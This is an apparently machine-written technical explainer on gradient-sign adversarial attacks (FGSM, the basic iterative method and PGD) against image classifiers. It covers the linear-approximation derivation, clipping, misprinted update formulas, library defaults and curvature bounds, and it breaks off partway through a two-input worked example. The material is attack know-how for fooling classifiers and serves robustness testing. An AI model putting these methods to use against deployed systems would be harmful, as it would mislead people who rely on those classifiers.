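# Iterative FGSM and the linearity assumption in multi-step adversarial attacks

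## Gradient-sign attacks and the linear approximation they rest on

The iterative fast gradient sign method (iterative FGSM) is an algorithm for making adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify them. People who test image classifiers use it to find out how small a change can cause an error.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), in which the attacker computes one gradient and takes one step. That step is the best one available if the model's error increases linearly all the way to the edge of the permitted range. Iterative FGSM extends this attack by covering the same range in many small steps and recomputing the gradient before each, so the linear approximation has to hold only over the length of one step. How far a test result from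 either attack can be trusted depends a good deal on how well the approximation holds.

### The loss, the input gradient and the epsilon ball

A classifier receives an image as a list x of n numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has n = 3,072. The classifier computes a probability for each class from x and predicts the class with the highest probability.

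The loss, written L(x, y), measures how wrong the model's output is for the true label y. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true label. This loss is about 0.11 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

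To do this, the attacker needs the input gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the n input values, with the weights held fixed. Backpropagation, which also computes the weight gradients in training, computes it in one forward and one backward pass through the network. Let g be this gradient and gᵢ its entry at the i-th input value. If gᵢ is 3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.03.

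The size of an attack's change to the input is usually limited by epsilon (ε), the most that any single input value may change. The largest single change is called the max norm, and the inputs within the limit form the epsilon ball, which is actually a box. It is a square if there are two pixels and has 2ⁿ corners if there are n. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) also lists three other measures, which are the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes and the Euclidean distance. None of these four measures matches human eyesight very well. Under the max norm, for example, changing one corner pixel by epsilon counts as much as changing every pixel by epsilon.

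The size of the change that epsilon allows depends on the scale of the inputs. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while many models take values from 0 to 1. An epsilon of 8 on the first scale is 8/255, or about 0.031, on the second, and an epsilon of 0.25 on the second is about 64 grey levels. Some models also shift and rescale their inputs, which changes the number again. In the best-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.007 to make GoogLeNet, an image classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. They describe 0.007 as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers; on a plain 0-to-1 scale, one grey level is only 0.0039. Goodfellow later added in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change was too small to show up in the 8-bit version of the picture that he published. The change was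 present in the 32-bit numbers given to the network, but saving the image as an ordinary file would have erased it.

### Deriving the one-step attack

Suppose the attacker adds a perturbation r to the input, with every entry rᵢ between −ε and ε. The true loss at x + r is some complicated function of r. FGSM replaces it by its linear approximation, the first-order Taylor expansion, which takes the value and the slope at x and extends them in a straight line:

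L(x + r, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + gₙrₙ

Each rᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢrᵢ is largest when rᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is as big as the ball allows, which means rᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Doing this for every input value gives the attack:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Substituting this r into the approximation gives a predicted gain in loss of ε · (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), where g₁, …, gₙ are the entries of the gradient.

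Suppose the gradient over three inputs is (2, −0.5, 0.1) and epsilon is 0.1. The FGSM perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), with a predicted gain of 0.1 × 2.6 = 0.26. Scaling the gradient itself down to fit in the box would give (0.1, −0.025, 0.005), with a predicted gain of only 0.213. The sign step gains more because the max norm limits each pixel separately, so even inputs with small gradients can be changed by the full epsilon without reducing the change allowed elsewhere. The sign in FGSM therefore comes from the choice of norm, not from anything about neural networks. Under a Euclidean limit, the same derivation gives a step along the gradient. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) uses this version in a critique discussed below.

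The result must still be a valid image, so implementations clip each pixel value to the range 0 to 255, or 0 to 1 (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). The clipped step is still optimal for the linear approximation, because each value contributes separately, but it increases the approximated loss by less. For example, a black pixel that the step would darken cannot change, so it contributes nothing. Attackers maximise the loss because it is easy to differentiate, but a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label, so they then have to check whether the label changed.

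FGSM approximates the loss with a first-order Taylor expansion. Every step after that is exact, so any failure to maximise the loss comes from the approximation.

### Logistic regression, where the step is exact

For logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, FGSM finds the most damaging input in the whole ball. The model computes a score w·x + b from a weight vector w and a constant b, and squashes the score into a probability. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, the loss is

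log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The input enters only through y(w·x + b), the margin, which is positive when the model is right and larger when it is more confident. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst input is simply the one with the lowest margin. And the margin is exactly linear in x. The attacker lowers it as far as possible by moving every input value by epsilon against the sign of y·wᵢ, which takes ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) off the margin. The loss gradient is a negative multiple of y·w at every point, so its sign prescribes this same move wherever in the ball the attacker computes it. The worst-case loss is then

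log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w·x + b)))

(The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues print multiplies the epsilon term by y as well, which is right only for y = +1.)

FGSM can find the exact worst-case step even when the linear approximation mispredicts how much the loss will rise. For a model whose absolute weights sum to 39.2, an input with a margin of 2, and an epsilon of 0.1, the loss starts at 0.13 and the approximation predicts a gain of 0.47. The margin actually drops by 3.92, to −1.92, and the loss rises by 1.93, about four times the prediction, because the curve steepens along the way. FGSM still reaches the corner with the highest loss because no entry of the gradient changes sign anywhere in the ball. This holds for any model: if the loss only rises or only falls as each input value increases, the gradient signs give the corner that maximizes it. A nearly linear loss is therefore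 sufficient for FGSM to work well, but not necessary.

A logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits after an FGSM step with epsilon 0.25. For a two-class linear model like this one, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the epsilon limit. This is no longer generally true with ten classes, because each class has its own weight vector and, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, a single perturbation usually cannot align with all of them.

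### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that small changes to an input can matter because a linear score adds up their effects. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should ignore changes that small. But if the n weights of a linear score have mean absolute value m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε · m · n. This shift grows in proportion to n, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

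The model in the worked example fits this description, with 784 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and an epsilon of 0.1. The shift is 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92, which lowers the probability of the true class from 88% to 13%, although each pixel contributes only a small part of it. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (n = 150,528) with the same mean weight, an epsilon of about 0.0005, or an eighth of a grey level, gives the same shift. Random noise has a much smaller effect. If each of the 784 pixels moves up or down by 0.1 at random with equal probability, and all the weights have the same size, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is 0.14.

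Tanay and Griffin reject this argument. They reply that the score w·x is also a sum over n inputs, so if the distributions of weights and pixels stay the same, the score grows with n too, and the ratio of the shift to the score stays constant. To show this, they enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, and trained a linear support vector machine (another standard linear classifier) on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Although n was more than fifty times larger for the enlarged images, fooling either classifier on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel (root mean square).

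The disagreement depends on how closely the weights align with ordinary inputs. Interpolated pixels nearly copy their neighbours, so the score and the worst-case shift grow together, and the objection holds. If the weights point in a direction unrelated to x, the terms of w·x largely cancel and the score falls behind the worst-case shift by a factor of roughly the square root of n, so dimension matters a great deal. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) uses this second case to prove that a comparatively short step flips the output of a network with random weights, because the function is close to linear in a fairly large region around the input and its value is small relative to its slope. Training makes the weights depend on the data, so neither result resolves the disagreement for trained networks.

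### What the attack achieved in 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked small, undefended models that are now of historical interest. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions. An RBF (radial basis function) network is about as nonlinear as a classifier gets, since each unit responds only to inputs near a stored centre.

| Model | Data | Epsilon | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
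|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier (linear scores) | MNIST, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST, 0 to 1 | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on its mistakes |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An epsilon of 0.25 is large, but the paper defends it on the grounds that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 value does not convert directly to grey levels, because preprocessing had scaled the inputs to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

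Some of the ten-point gap between the first two rows may be adversarial examples that the single step missed, so the gap does not show that the maxout network was more robust than the linear one. An attack's error rate is only a lower bound on the true worst-case error rate, and FGSM comes closer to the worst case on a model with linear scores than on a nonlinear network.

### Pockets or straight lines

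Adversarial examples had been known for about a year at that point. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found them with a much slower optimiser and suggested, only as a possibility, that they were caused by nonlinearity rather than linearity. Because deep networks are highly nonlinear, their input space might contain countless tiny pockets of misclassified points. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a real number drawn at random is practically never rational. In the same way, a test set might never contain an adversarial example even though every test image had one nearby. This explanation fit poorly with their own finding that shallow linear classifiers were vulnerable too.

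Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, a claim known as the linear explanation. Designers choose components such as the ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged) because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but small changes to the input then add up as they do in a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues based their argument partly on the fact that an attack as crude as FGSM works at all. They also traced the outputs of a maxout network along the FGSM direction and found long, nearly straight stretches, with the wrong labels filling one continuous region rather than small, separate pockets. Different models also tended to make the same mistakes, which is hard to explain if the pockets are scattered at random. When a maxout network and a softmax classifier both misclassified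 an example, they agreed on the wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks.

The traced lines are convincing evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. They are weaker evidence than they seem for linearity inside a small epsilon ball, because they run far outside any ball that a tester would use. In a similar plot for a photograph of a car, Goodfellow scaled the perturbation from −10 to +10 and described the outputs as linear "far from the data".

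### Three claims about linearity

Discussions of FGSM often run together three statements that need separate evidence:

- The loss is nearly linear over the whole epsilon ball. This is the assumption behind FGSM, which computes one gradient and then goes straight to a corner.
- The loss is nearly linear over one small step, starting from wherever the attack has got to. Iterative FGSM needs only this.
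- Adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. This is the linear explanation, and neither attack depends on it.

In the first two, "nearly linear" means that the gradient stays roughly constant. A ReLU network, which consists of many linear pieces joined at creases, can meet this condition without staying on a single piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) draws this distinction before testing it.

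A gradient that barely changes across the whole epsilon-ball also barely changes over any step inside it, but a gradient can change little over each small step and still change a lot across the ball. The iterative attack can therefore work on a loss that is too curved for FGSM. In an example with a single input value and an epsilon of 8 grey levels, moving the value by r changes the loss by 6r − r². The slope at the start is 6, so FGSM moves the full 8 levels and predicts a gain of 48. The loss actually falls by 16, so the prediction is off by 64. Iterative FGSM with steps of one level gains 5, then 3, then 1, and stops at the top of the curve with a total gain of 9. The linear prediction for each of these steps is off by only 1.

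A successful FGSM attack does not show that the loss is nearly linear over the ball either. The loss only has to be high enough at one corner for the label to change, and in the logistic regression example the label changed even though the prediction was wrong by a factor of four. The advantage of many steps over one is more informative. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) calls the linear theory foundational but argues that it does not explain well why iterative attacks beat FGSM. This objection is decisive against near-linearity over the whole ball, because on an exactly linear loss the first step already reaches the best corner and recomputing the gradient adds nothing. It has less force against the linear explanation, since a loss might be straight enough for one step to find most adversarial examples and still curved enough for further steps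 to find the rest.

The linear explanation can also fail where both approximations hold perfectly. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100-by-100 images whose left halves were random noise and whose right halves were all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier separated them without error, ignoring the noise and weighting the right half evenly. Pushing an image to the class boundary turned its right half mid-grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes. The model is linear everywhere and has no adversarial examples, so linearity alone is not enough to cause them. The boundary must also pass close to the data. They add that the perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, whereas those that fool GoogLeNet look like fine noise.

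The linear explanation has the advantage of accounting for how easy adversarial examples are to find. According to geometric arguments, most points in a high-dimensional space lie near any boundary that splits it into two sizeable parts. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) observes that these arguments explain why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why a method that takes as little computation as FGSM finds them. More than a decade on, researchers have not agreed on a cause, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They propose a rival explanation, superposition, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so that the features interfere. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists local linearity as one of several proposed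 causes, along with the shape of high-dimensional decision boundaries and models' reliance on predictive but fragile features.

A tester doesn't need to settle whether the linear explanation is correct. Evidence that networks curve sharply within the epsilon ball would weaken that explanation and make FGSM results hard to trust, but for the iterative attack it would mainly be a reason to take more, shorter steps.

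## Running the iterative attack, step by step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced iterative FGSM under the name basic iterative method, or BIM, which many papers and software libraries still use. Their version works on pixel values from 0 to 255. The attacker picks epsilon, a step size alpha and a step count N, and then follows these steps:

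1. Start with a copy of the original image x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current copy, using the true label y.
3. Add alpha to every pixel value with a positive gradient entry, and subtract alpha from every one with a negative entry.
4. Clip each value to within epsilon of its original value, and to the range 0 to 255.
5. Return to step 2 until N steps are complete.

In pseudocode, with every operation acting on each pixel value separately:

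```
x_adv = x
repeat N times:
    g     = gradient of L(x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
    x_adv = max(0,   x - epsilon, x_adv)
    x_adv = min(255, x + epsilon, x_adv)
return x_adv
```

With N = 1 and alpha equal to epsilon, this is FGSM. Each repetition needs a new gradient, so a ten-step attack takes about ten times as much computation as FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues set alpha to one grey level and took slightly more steps than a pixel needs to reach the edge of the ball. (How to choose the two numbers is the subject of a later section.)

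### What the clipping does to one pixel

The last two lines of the loop make up the clipping formula. If x is a pixel's original value and x′ its value after the latest step, then

Clip(x′) = min{255, x + ε, max{0, x − ε, x′}}

The inner maximum raises x′ if it has fallen too low, and the outer minimum lowers it if it has risen too high. Each of the five terms can determine the result, as these cases with an epsilon of 8 show:

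| Original value x | Value after the step x′ | Clipped value | Term that determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105 | 105 | x′ |
| 100 | 109 | 108 | x + ε |
| 100 | 91 | 92 | x − ε |
| 250 | 256 | 255 | 255 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The x in the formula is the original value at every step. If a programmer uses the previous step's value instead, the limits move with each step and no longer bound the total change.

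A pixel that has reached a limit can still move back inside it. If the pixel at 108 has a negative gradient at the next step, it moves to 107. Unlike FGSM, the iterative attack can therefore leave pixels anywhere between the two limits. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that, in images they made with an epsilon of 32, the iterative attacks produced finer perturbations than FGSM and didn't always finish on the border of the ball.

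Some papers deliberately leave the epsilon limit out of the formula. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) sets alpha to epsilon divided by the number of steps, so the changes can't add up to more than epsilon. The attack still has to clip to the valid pixel range. With this step size, a pixel reaches the edge of the epsilon ball only if all its steps go the same way. If one of ten steps goes the opposite way, the pixel ends up 0.8 epsilon from its original value.

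### Mistakes in printed versions of the formula

Several papers print the update incorrectly, and code that follows them can produce a much weaker or much stronger attack than intended. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 and its gradient is positive at all ten steps, the correct loop with an epsilon of 8 and an alpha of 1 takes it to 108.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the attack correctly in words, but its formula clips each step rather than the total change. A step of 1 is within the limit of 8, so the clip has no effect, and ten steps in the same direction move the pixel by 10. (The formula also starts from 0 instead of the original image.) *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* (2026) prints the update with no clip at all, with the same result. Either version makes a model look less robust than it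 is, because the attack exceeds the limit.

The formula in *Exploiting Epistemic Uncertainty of the Deep Learning Models to Generate Adversarial Samples* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) has the opposite error. It adds each new step to the original image instead of the current one, so the changes never accumulate. After ten steps the pixel is still at 101. A model tested this way would look far more robust than it is, because no pixel can move more than alpha from its original value.

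*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the loop standard under the name projected gradient descent (PGD), but its formula contains a subtler slip. It updates the current image using the gradient at the original one. If the formula were coded literally, every step would go in the same direction, and with enough steps the attack would end at the corner that FGSM reaches in one. The pixel would still arrive at 108, so checking the size of the change would not reveal the error.

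Their results show that they did not keep the direction fixed across steps. On CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8, one of their networks kept an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 PGD steps of size 2. If the direction had been fixed, those 20 steps would have covered 40 grey levels, enough to push any pixel across the whole ball to the FGSM corner, and the two accuracies would have been equal.

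Three checks on the output catch all of these errors:

- No pixel should differ from the original by more than epsilon, even when N times alpha is well above epsilon.
- After several steps, some pixels should differ by more than alpha.
- On a nonlinear network, the result should usually differ from the FGSM result.

Coding errors do get into published results, though a wrong formula in a paper doesn't prove that its code was wrong. *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning* (Carlini, 2019) examined DEEPSEC, a platform that re-implemented many attacks and defences to compare them. On MNIST with an epsilon of 0.3, DEEPSEC reported success rates of 75.6% for BIM and 82.4% for PGD, where earlier work had reported 100%. For FGSM, Carlini ran his own implementation on DEEPSEC's model and fooled it 66% of the time, against the reported 30.4%. The FGSM comparison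 is stronger evidence of a coding error because it used the same model and changed only the attack code.

### Aiming for a particular label

The loop described so far is untargeted, meaning that it pushes the image away from its true label and accepts any wrong label as a success. In the targeted form, the attacker chooses a label and tries to make the model predict it. This takes two changes to the update. The loss uses the target label instead of the true one, and the step goes against the gradient instead of along it:

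x_adv ← Clip(x_adv − α · sign(gradient of L(x_adv, y_target)))

The sign changes because making the target more probable means lowering its cross-entropy loss. Using the target label without the minus sign makes the target less probable, while using the minus sign with the true label makes the model more confident in the right answer.

Kurakin and colleagues wanted a targeted attack because ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, some of them very similar. An untargeted attack can succeed by making the model confuse one breed of sled dog with another, which isn't a very interesting mistake. Their iterative least-likely-class method targets the label to which the model gives the lowest probability on the original image. For a well-trained classifier, this label is usually very different from the true one, so the model might mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

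Reaching a specific label is harder than reaching any wrong label, but targeting a specific label can still be a good way to cause errors. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient and often less accurate substitute for attacking every possible target and keeping the closest result.

### The first large test

Kurakin and colleagues compared the three attacks on an undefended Inception v3, an image classifier Google researchers published in 2015. They attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with epsilon from 2 to 128 grey levels. For each setting they measured top-1 accuracy (how often the model's first choice is the true label) and top-5 accuracy (how often the true label is among its first five choices).

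FGSM halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest epsilon and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy then stayed at about the same level until epsilon reached 32, and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. This plateau is hard to reconcile with a loss that is nearly linear over the whole ball, because moving sixteen times as far in the same direction would then raise the loss about sixteen times as much. The later fall is simpler to explain, because at large epsilons FGSM distorts the image so much that people can't recognise it either.

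The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM when epsilon was below 48, but stopped improving above that. We can learn little about the two attacks from FGSM's advantage at larger epsilons, because an image that nobody can recognise isn't a useful adversarial example. Kurakin and colleagues limited the rest of their experiments to an epsilon of 16 or less. Even at small epsilons, the least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most images, more than the other attacks did.

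For an experiment with printed photographs, which a later section covers, they also ran each attack on small batches of 102 random images. The model's top-1 accuracy on the digital files, before any printing, was as follows:

| Epsilon | FGSM | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |

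Accuracy on unmodified images ranged from 72% to 85%, depending on the batch. Each entry in the table comes from a different batch of only 102 images, so a figure near 30% has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and small differences between entries are not meaningful. But the gap between the two iterative attacks at epsilons of 8 and 16 is much too large to be chance. Both attacks searched balls of the same size around images from the same collection, with the same step size and step count. Since the least-likely-class method fooled the model on practically every image, nearly all the images that survived the basic iterative method must have had adversarial examples that it failed to find. Reporting 26.5% as the model's robust accuracy (the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack) would have overstated it by about 26 points.

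### PGD and the random starts

In the max norm, PGD is the same loop with a different starting point. Mądry and colleagues start from a uniformly random point in the epsilon ball, whereas BIM starts from the original image. The "projection" in PGD's name moves a point that has left the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. For a box, clipping each value separately gives that nearest point, so projection and clipping are the same operation, as *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers* (2025) describes. Tuna and colleagues are mistaken when they write that PGD projects instead of clipping. The two operations differ only for other sets, such as a Euclidean ball.

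A random start lets the attacker run the attack several times on one image and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues used random starts to test whether an attack that follows gradients uphill tends to get stuck at poor local maxima, where the loss is higher than anywhere nearby but may be well below the highest value in the ball. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continuing until the loss stopped rising. They tested both normally trained networks and adversarially trained ones, which had learned from adversarial examples made against their own weights at that point in training.

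The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, even though the end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball. The loss dipped along the line from one end point to another, so the runs had found many separate maxima of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

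It would be a mistake to conclude that one run is enough. Their own results for an adversarially trained MNIST network, with an epsilon of 0.3, show what more runs can add:

| Attack | Accuracy with 1 start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The network's accuracy on clean digits was 98.8%. With 40 steps, the attack lowered it by 5.6 points from one start and 8.4 points from twenty, a 50% larger drop. This is compatible with the clustered losses. If an image's final losses all lie close to the value at which its label changes, most runs can fail while one succeeds, and one success is enough to show that the image is not robust. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) likewise reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against models trained for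 robustness.

### What the libraries run today

Torchattacks, an attack library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, implements BIM as Kurakin and colleagues defined it, apart from the scale and the default settings. It takes pixel values from 0 to 1, recomputes the gradient at the current image and clips to both the epsilon ball and the valid pixel range. By default it takes 10 steps with a step size (alpha) of 2/255 and an epsilon of 8/255. Setting the number of steps to 0 selects the 2016 rule for the step count but leaves alpha at 2/255, so reproducing the original attack also requires changing alpha to 1/255. For a targeted attack, the code negates the loss and then adds the step, which is equivalent to subtracting the step without negating the loss. The library's PGD has the same defaults plus a random start.

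Libraries differ in how they distinguish BIM from PGD. CleverHans, an older library, implements both in one class and switches between them with the random-start setting. In Foolbox, BIM defaults to 10 steps of 0.2 epsilon from the original image, while PGD, according to the documentation of an earlier Foolbox version, defaults to 40 steps of epsilon/30 from a random point. Running both with these defaults changes the start, the step size and the step count together, so a tester can't attribute the difference in results to any one of them. A report that names only "BIM" or "PGD" therefore omits settings a reader needs to repeat the test.

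A good implementation of the decade-old attack still does well. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 attack implementations, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each by how close it came to the smallest successful perturbations any attack found, with 100% as a perfect match. Under the max norm, Foolbox's BIM scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet, placing in the top five on both; the leading attacks scored 97.6% and 99.2%. FGSM scored 62.9% on CIFAR-10.

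The same attack could score very differently in different libraries. Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 77.5% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library. The Toolbox version made five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its budget sooner. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to audit an implementation before relying on it, because public libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code.

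## Why small steps keep the linear approximation accurate

When a loss is smooth, the error of its linear approximation grows with the square of the step length, so halving the step quarters the error per step. The attack needs twice as many steps to cover the same distance, which makes the total error half as large. This smaller error gives Iterative FGSM its advantage over FGSM.

### How the error grows with the step

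Suppose the loss has continuous second derivatives. They form a square table H, called the Hessian, whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient entry gᵢ changes as the j-th input value changes. For a step v from the point x, Taylor's theorem gives

L(x + v, y) = L(x, y) + g·v + ½ vᵀHv

Here g·v is g₁v₁ + … + gₙvₙ, and vᵀHv is the sum of Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all pairs of inputs. H is evaluated at some point between x and x + v. The terms before the last one make up the linear approximation, so the last term is the approximation's entire error.

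Now suppose the curvature is limited. That is, there is a number K (optimisation papers usually write L) such that vᵀHv never exceeds K times the squared max norm of v, in either direction, anywhere in the epsilon ball. The errors are then limited too:

- One step of size alpha has an error of at most Kα²/2.
- FGSM's single step of size epsilon has an error of at most Kε²/2.
- N steps of size alpha have a total error of at most N · Kα²/2.

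If we write N as c · ε/α, where c is the path length in multiples of ε, the total error is at most c · K · ε · α/2. This bound goes to zero as α shrinks, provided c stays bounded. An attack that takes ten steps of ε/10 has c = 1 and a bound one tenth of FGSM's. With twenty such steps, c is 2 and the bound is one fifth of FGSM's.

The total error here is the gap between the actual rise in the loss and the sum of the predicted rises, each computed from a fresh gradient. In the earlier example with one input, where moving the value by r changes the loss by 6r − r², the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so K is 2. The error bound is therefore 64 for a step of 8 and 1 for a step of 1, which matches the actual errors.

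*The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux, 2020) proves the one-step bound for sign steps that lower a function instead of raising it. Its condition is slightly stronger than the one above. The absolute changes in the gradient entries must add up to at most a constant times the largest change in any input. This constant is at least K. It lies between the largest curvature along any direction, measured with the Euclidean norm, and n times that curvature, and is closest to the upper end when the loss curves along directions that involve many inputs equally.

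Suppose a loss on CIFAR-10 (n = 3,072, values from 0 to 1) has a curvature of 1 along one direction that involves every input value equally, and none along any other. K is then 3,072. For an FGSM step with an epsilon of 8/255, the linear approximation can be off by up to 1.5. This is a large error, since the loss is only 2.3 when a model gives ten classes equal probability. For a step of 2/255, the error is at most 0.09, and the total over four such steps is at most 0.38.

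A tester can't calculate these figures for a real network. Balles and colleagues point out that computing their constant is NP-hard even for a single known Hessian, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it when n is large. The bound therefore shows how the error scales with alpha, but it is much less useful for choosing alpha in advance.

### When a step is sure to raise the loss

An unclipped sign step has a predicted gain of α‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is shorthand for |g₁| + … + |gₙ|. No other step of max norm alpha has a larger predicted gain, a fact that *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) uses to explain optimisers that train networks with sign steps. Since the prediction can be too high by at most Kα²/2, the true gain is at least

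α‖g‖₁ − Kα²/2

This is positive whenever

α < 2‖g‖₁/K

This condition uses the gradient at the current point, so the limit on alpha changes as the attack proceeds. The limit is tighter wherever the gradient is small, including near a smooth maximum.

The guaranteed gain is largest at half the limit, α = ‖g‖₁/K, where it equals ‖g‖₁²/(2K). Balles and colleagues treat this as the natural step size for a sign method, and *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) states the same rule for training. Iterative FGSM instead keeps α fixed, partly because K is unknown. A step below the limit is sufficient to raise the loss but not necessary, because a much longer step can still raise it if the loss curves upwards along the step.

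When a network has small gradients and high curvature, the linear approximation is reliable only over small steps. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by rewarding correct guesses and found that they had smaller input gradients, with less stable directions, than ordinarily trained models. A six-layer reward-trained network kept 56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, against 5% for its ordinary counterpart. Zou and colleagues attribute this partly to PGD steps that are limited in magnitude, but a small gradient doesn't shorten a sign step. It lowers the predicted gain in loss, so curvature can cancel that gain more easily. Adversarial examples made on ordinary models still fooled the reward-trained ones, so PGD had failed to find some of their errors.

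### A worked example with two inputs

Take a model with two input values and an epsilon of 1. Let a and b be the changes to the two values, each between −1 and 1, and let the loss, counted from its starting value, be

2a + b − 2.2ab

The attack starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 0. The gradient at (a, b) is (2 − 2.2b, 1 − 2.2a), so the loss is linear in each input when the other is fixed, but the slope depends on the other input's value. For this loss, vᵀHv is −4.4 times the product of the changes in a and b, so K = 4.4.

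At the start the gradient is (2, 1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves straight to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 3 there, but the true loss is 2 + 1 − 2.2 = 0.8. The error of 2.2 equals the upper bound, 4.4 × 1²/2.

Iterative FGSM with an alpha of 0.25 does much better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point after the step | Predicted gain | Actual gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
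| 1 | (2, 1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.6125 | 0.6125 |
| 2 | (1.45, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.475 | 0.3375 | 0.95 |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.1) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.3875 | 1.3375 |
| 4 | (1.45, −0.65) | (1, 0) | 0.525 | 0.6625 | 2 |
| 5 | (2, −1.2) | (1, −0.25) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | (2.55, −1.2) | (1, −0.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
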